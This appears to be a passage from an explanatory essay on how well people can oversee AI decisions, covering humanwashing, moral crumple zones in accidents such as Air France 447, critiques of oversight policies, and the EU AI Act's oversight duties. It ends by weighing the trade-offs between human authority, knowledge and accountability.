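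Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accept that an AI which learns from human feedback is part of a real loop, but point out that nobody designs learning loops to provide oversight. A person who labels an image may improve the model that a hospital later uses, but she can't stop that model from making a mistake. If she saw the current AI's advice before she labelled the image, her label may not even reflect her own judgement.

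#### The independent voter

The forecasting site Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a median. Suppose five people put the chance of an event at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60%, so the median is 30%. If the person at 10% raises her forecast to 25%, the median stays at 30%. If she raises it to 90%, the median rises to 40%.

An individual forecaster has little influence and no control over what anyone does with the community's forecast, and nobody holds her responsible for it. But she can take her time, look for information and skip questions she knows nothing about. Spiro's comparison with language models showed that the method makes good use of what such people know. Forecasters can usually see the current median, so their votes are not fully independent.

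### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which people were held responsible despite having only limited control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In these accidents, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They had influence and control, but lacked the information to use them well. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on "human error".

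When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected, and the plane crashed four minutes and twenty seconds later. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, where the job is more monitoring than flying. The autopilot had worked as certified because it handed over control in the specified way. Elish argues that by this standard, only the pilots could have malfunctioned.

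In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and the car's own automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and Uber faced no criminal charges.

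Elish chose these cases to explain an idea, so they can't show how often it happens. She also studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a machine that gave patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer instead of the technicians. The accidents had become public only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. This suggests that a careful investigation before anyone names a culprit can protect operators.

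These people were also controlling machines in real time, whereas a loan officer or judge usually has longer to think. But a loan officer can have too little information, and if she must decide 200 cases a day, she has little more time than the pilots did.

### Can people do what oversight rules ask of them?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies. Some forbid decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm they cause.

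People can oversee AI well in some tasks, so the claim that they cannot is too sweeping. In Campagner and colleagues' analysis, doctors reading spinal X-rays told the AI's good advice from its bad advice very well, but those judging bowel inflammation were right only about half the time when they overrode the AI. Because results differ so much between tasks, nobody can assume that a particular kind of oversight works.

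Green therefore proposes requiring an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the algorithm. This would let people check promises of oversight that are otherwise vague, but it would also delay useful systems.

Wilson and colleagues criticise the phrase "human in the loop" as ambiguous. If a friend keeps you in the loop, you receive information but needn't act on it. In a robot's control loop, a controller receives information from sensors and sends instructions back to the motors. An organisation can exploit this ambiguity by saying that a person is in the loop when she only receives information. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and recommend asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence supports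 the claim.

Organisations can benefit from such labels under European data-protection law, because some of its safeguards apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. They may hope to avoid those safeguards by adding a nominal reviewer. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole with something close to a legal test of influence. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

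*Humanwashing* makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how common the practice is. It also treats any person with "no evident effect" as suspect, which could be unfair to a good safety monitor, who has no reason to intervene while all goes well. Planting known errors would show whether the monitor is paying attention.

People can also become mere inputs when nobody has restricted them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, define AI delegation as adopting an AI's answer in an important decision with little checking, comparison or thought. Asking a chatbot for background information needn't count. A patient who lets the chatbot decide whether she sees a doctor is delegating, even though she has complete control and no employer is hurrying her. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also ask whether people who supervise an AI at work have the time,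 information, incentives and mental engagement to contest its recommendations.

They concede that current studies don't establish that delegation is widespread, because most measure intentions or self-reported use. They propose measuring, among other things, how often people adopt advice that conflicts with their own earlier view. The experiments with film questions come close to this, but little depended on the answers.

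### Why keep a human decision-maker anyway?

Even if people seldom correct an AI well, there are reasons to leave decisions with them that don't depend on accuracy.

One is accountability. A person who answers for a decision can explain it, and expecting to have to explain it may make her more careful. In the survey of knowledge workers, 116 of the 319 participants mentioned avoiding bad outcomes as a reason to think critically. One, a pharmacist, double-checked her professional-development documents because mistakes could have led to her suspension.

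But the person who answers for a decision doesn't have to be the one who reviewed it. Managers choose the AI and decide how many cases each reviewer gets. If they answer for the AI's mistakes, they have a reason to give reviewers enough time. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because machines can't be held accountable. She objects to blaming the operators while ignoring the people who designed and ran the system.

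People affected by a decision may also want to appeal to a person. Where European data-protection law permits a fully automated decision with serious consequences, the person affected can usually ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. This can bring in information the AI lacks. A rejected borrower might explain that he missed payments while he was in hospital.

Appeals also direct human attention to cases where it is more likely to matter. Suppose an AI rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. If 30 of those 50 appeal, along with 70 others, the reviewer sees 100 cases in which the AI was wrong 30% of the time instead of 5%. She can therefore be useful even if she is less accurate than the AI on ordinary applications. But appeals don't help the 20 wrongly rejected applicants who didn't appeal.

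Decisions also involve values that accuracy scores don't capture. Suppose an AI correctly estimates a 20% chance that a growth is cancerous. A patient who considers an unnecessary operation a third as bad as a missed cancer should have the operation only if the chance is above 25%. A patient who considers it a tenth as bad should have it if the chance is above about 9%. The two patients should therefore make opposite decisions on the same forecast.

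Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, goes further and argues that no reward can make up for losing the ability to direct one's own life. He compares people who let a benevolent AI decide everything with the "happy slaves" whom American slaveholders cited to defend slavery. The comparison is persuasive as an argument against handing over every important decision, but not against handing over minor ones, since hardly anyone feels diminished when a navigation app chooses the route.

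The argument from autonomy also concerns decisions about one's own life, so it supports giving a patient the final say about her operation, but not giving a loan officer the final say about someone else's mortgage.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that providers design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants, deciding who gets credit and marking exams. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

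- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

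These rules cover control well and information fairly well. They set no minimum time per case, though "support" could include enough time. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers change outcomes. People who are aware of over-reliance may still over-rely on the system, especially if they have two minutes for each case.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person accepted 30% of false matches and their errors were independent, 9% would get past both. The figure would be 30% if the same lookalikes fooled both people. Both are checking a match the AI has already suggested, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

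Article 14 does not apply yet. The main high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by European safety law, such as medical devices.

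### Keeping authority or keeping knowledge

A person who has the final say after seeing advice keeps her authority, but she may abandon what she knew. An organisation can preserve her judgement by recording it before she sees the advice and putting it into a fixed rule, but then she no longer makes the decision. The table compares four arrangements, using the numbers from the 100-case example and assuming yes-or-no questions and independent errors. Influence means how often changing one person's first judgement would change the outcome.

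| Arrangement | One person's influence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Records unadvised judgement? | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person who approves everything | 0 | 80.0 | No | The person, in name only |
| One advised person | 46 | 80.2 | No | The person |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 38 | 82.6 | Yes | The rule |
| Vote by nine unadvised people | 14 | 90.1 | Yes | The rule |

The nine-person vote is the most accurate arrangement, but each voter has less influence than anyone in the other arrangements except the approver, who has none. The vote uses a great deal of human knowledge without giving any individual much power. It also takes nine times the labour of a single judge, and the gain in accuracy would be smaller with real voters because they would share some errors.

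A fixed rule can still waste the knowledge it collects. Suppose only one of the nine knows that a patient broke his leg this morning. The other eight will outvote her. Voting works well for knowledge that many people have and the AI lacks, but badly for something that only one person knows. She needs either the authority to decide or a way to tell the others.

An organisation could combine the two approaches by recording everyone's answer before showing any advice and letting a rule settle ordinary cases. Any participant could stop a case by reporting a fact that the rule doesn't consider, and the manager who chose the rule would be responsible for its results. This process would be too slow for decisions in a cockpit. Nobody seems to have tested it, and people might stop too many cases or too few.

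When knowledge, authority and responsibility conflict, designers have to choose which to protect. An aircraft needs someone with the authority to act at once, even if a panel would judge better. A forecasting team loses little by giving its members no authority, because its main purpose is to collect their judgments. A welfare agency might accept a slightly less accurate process so that a claimant can question the official responsible and get the decision changed.
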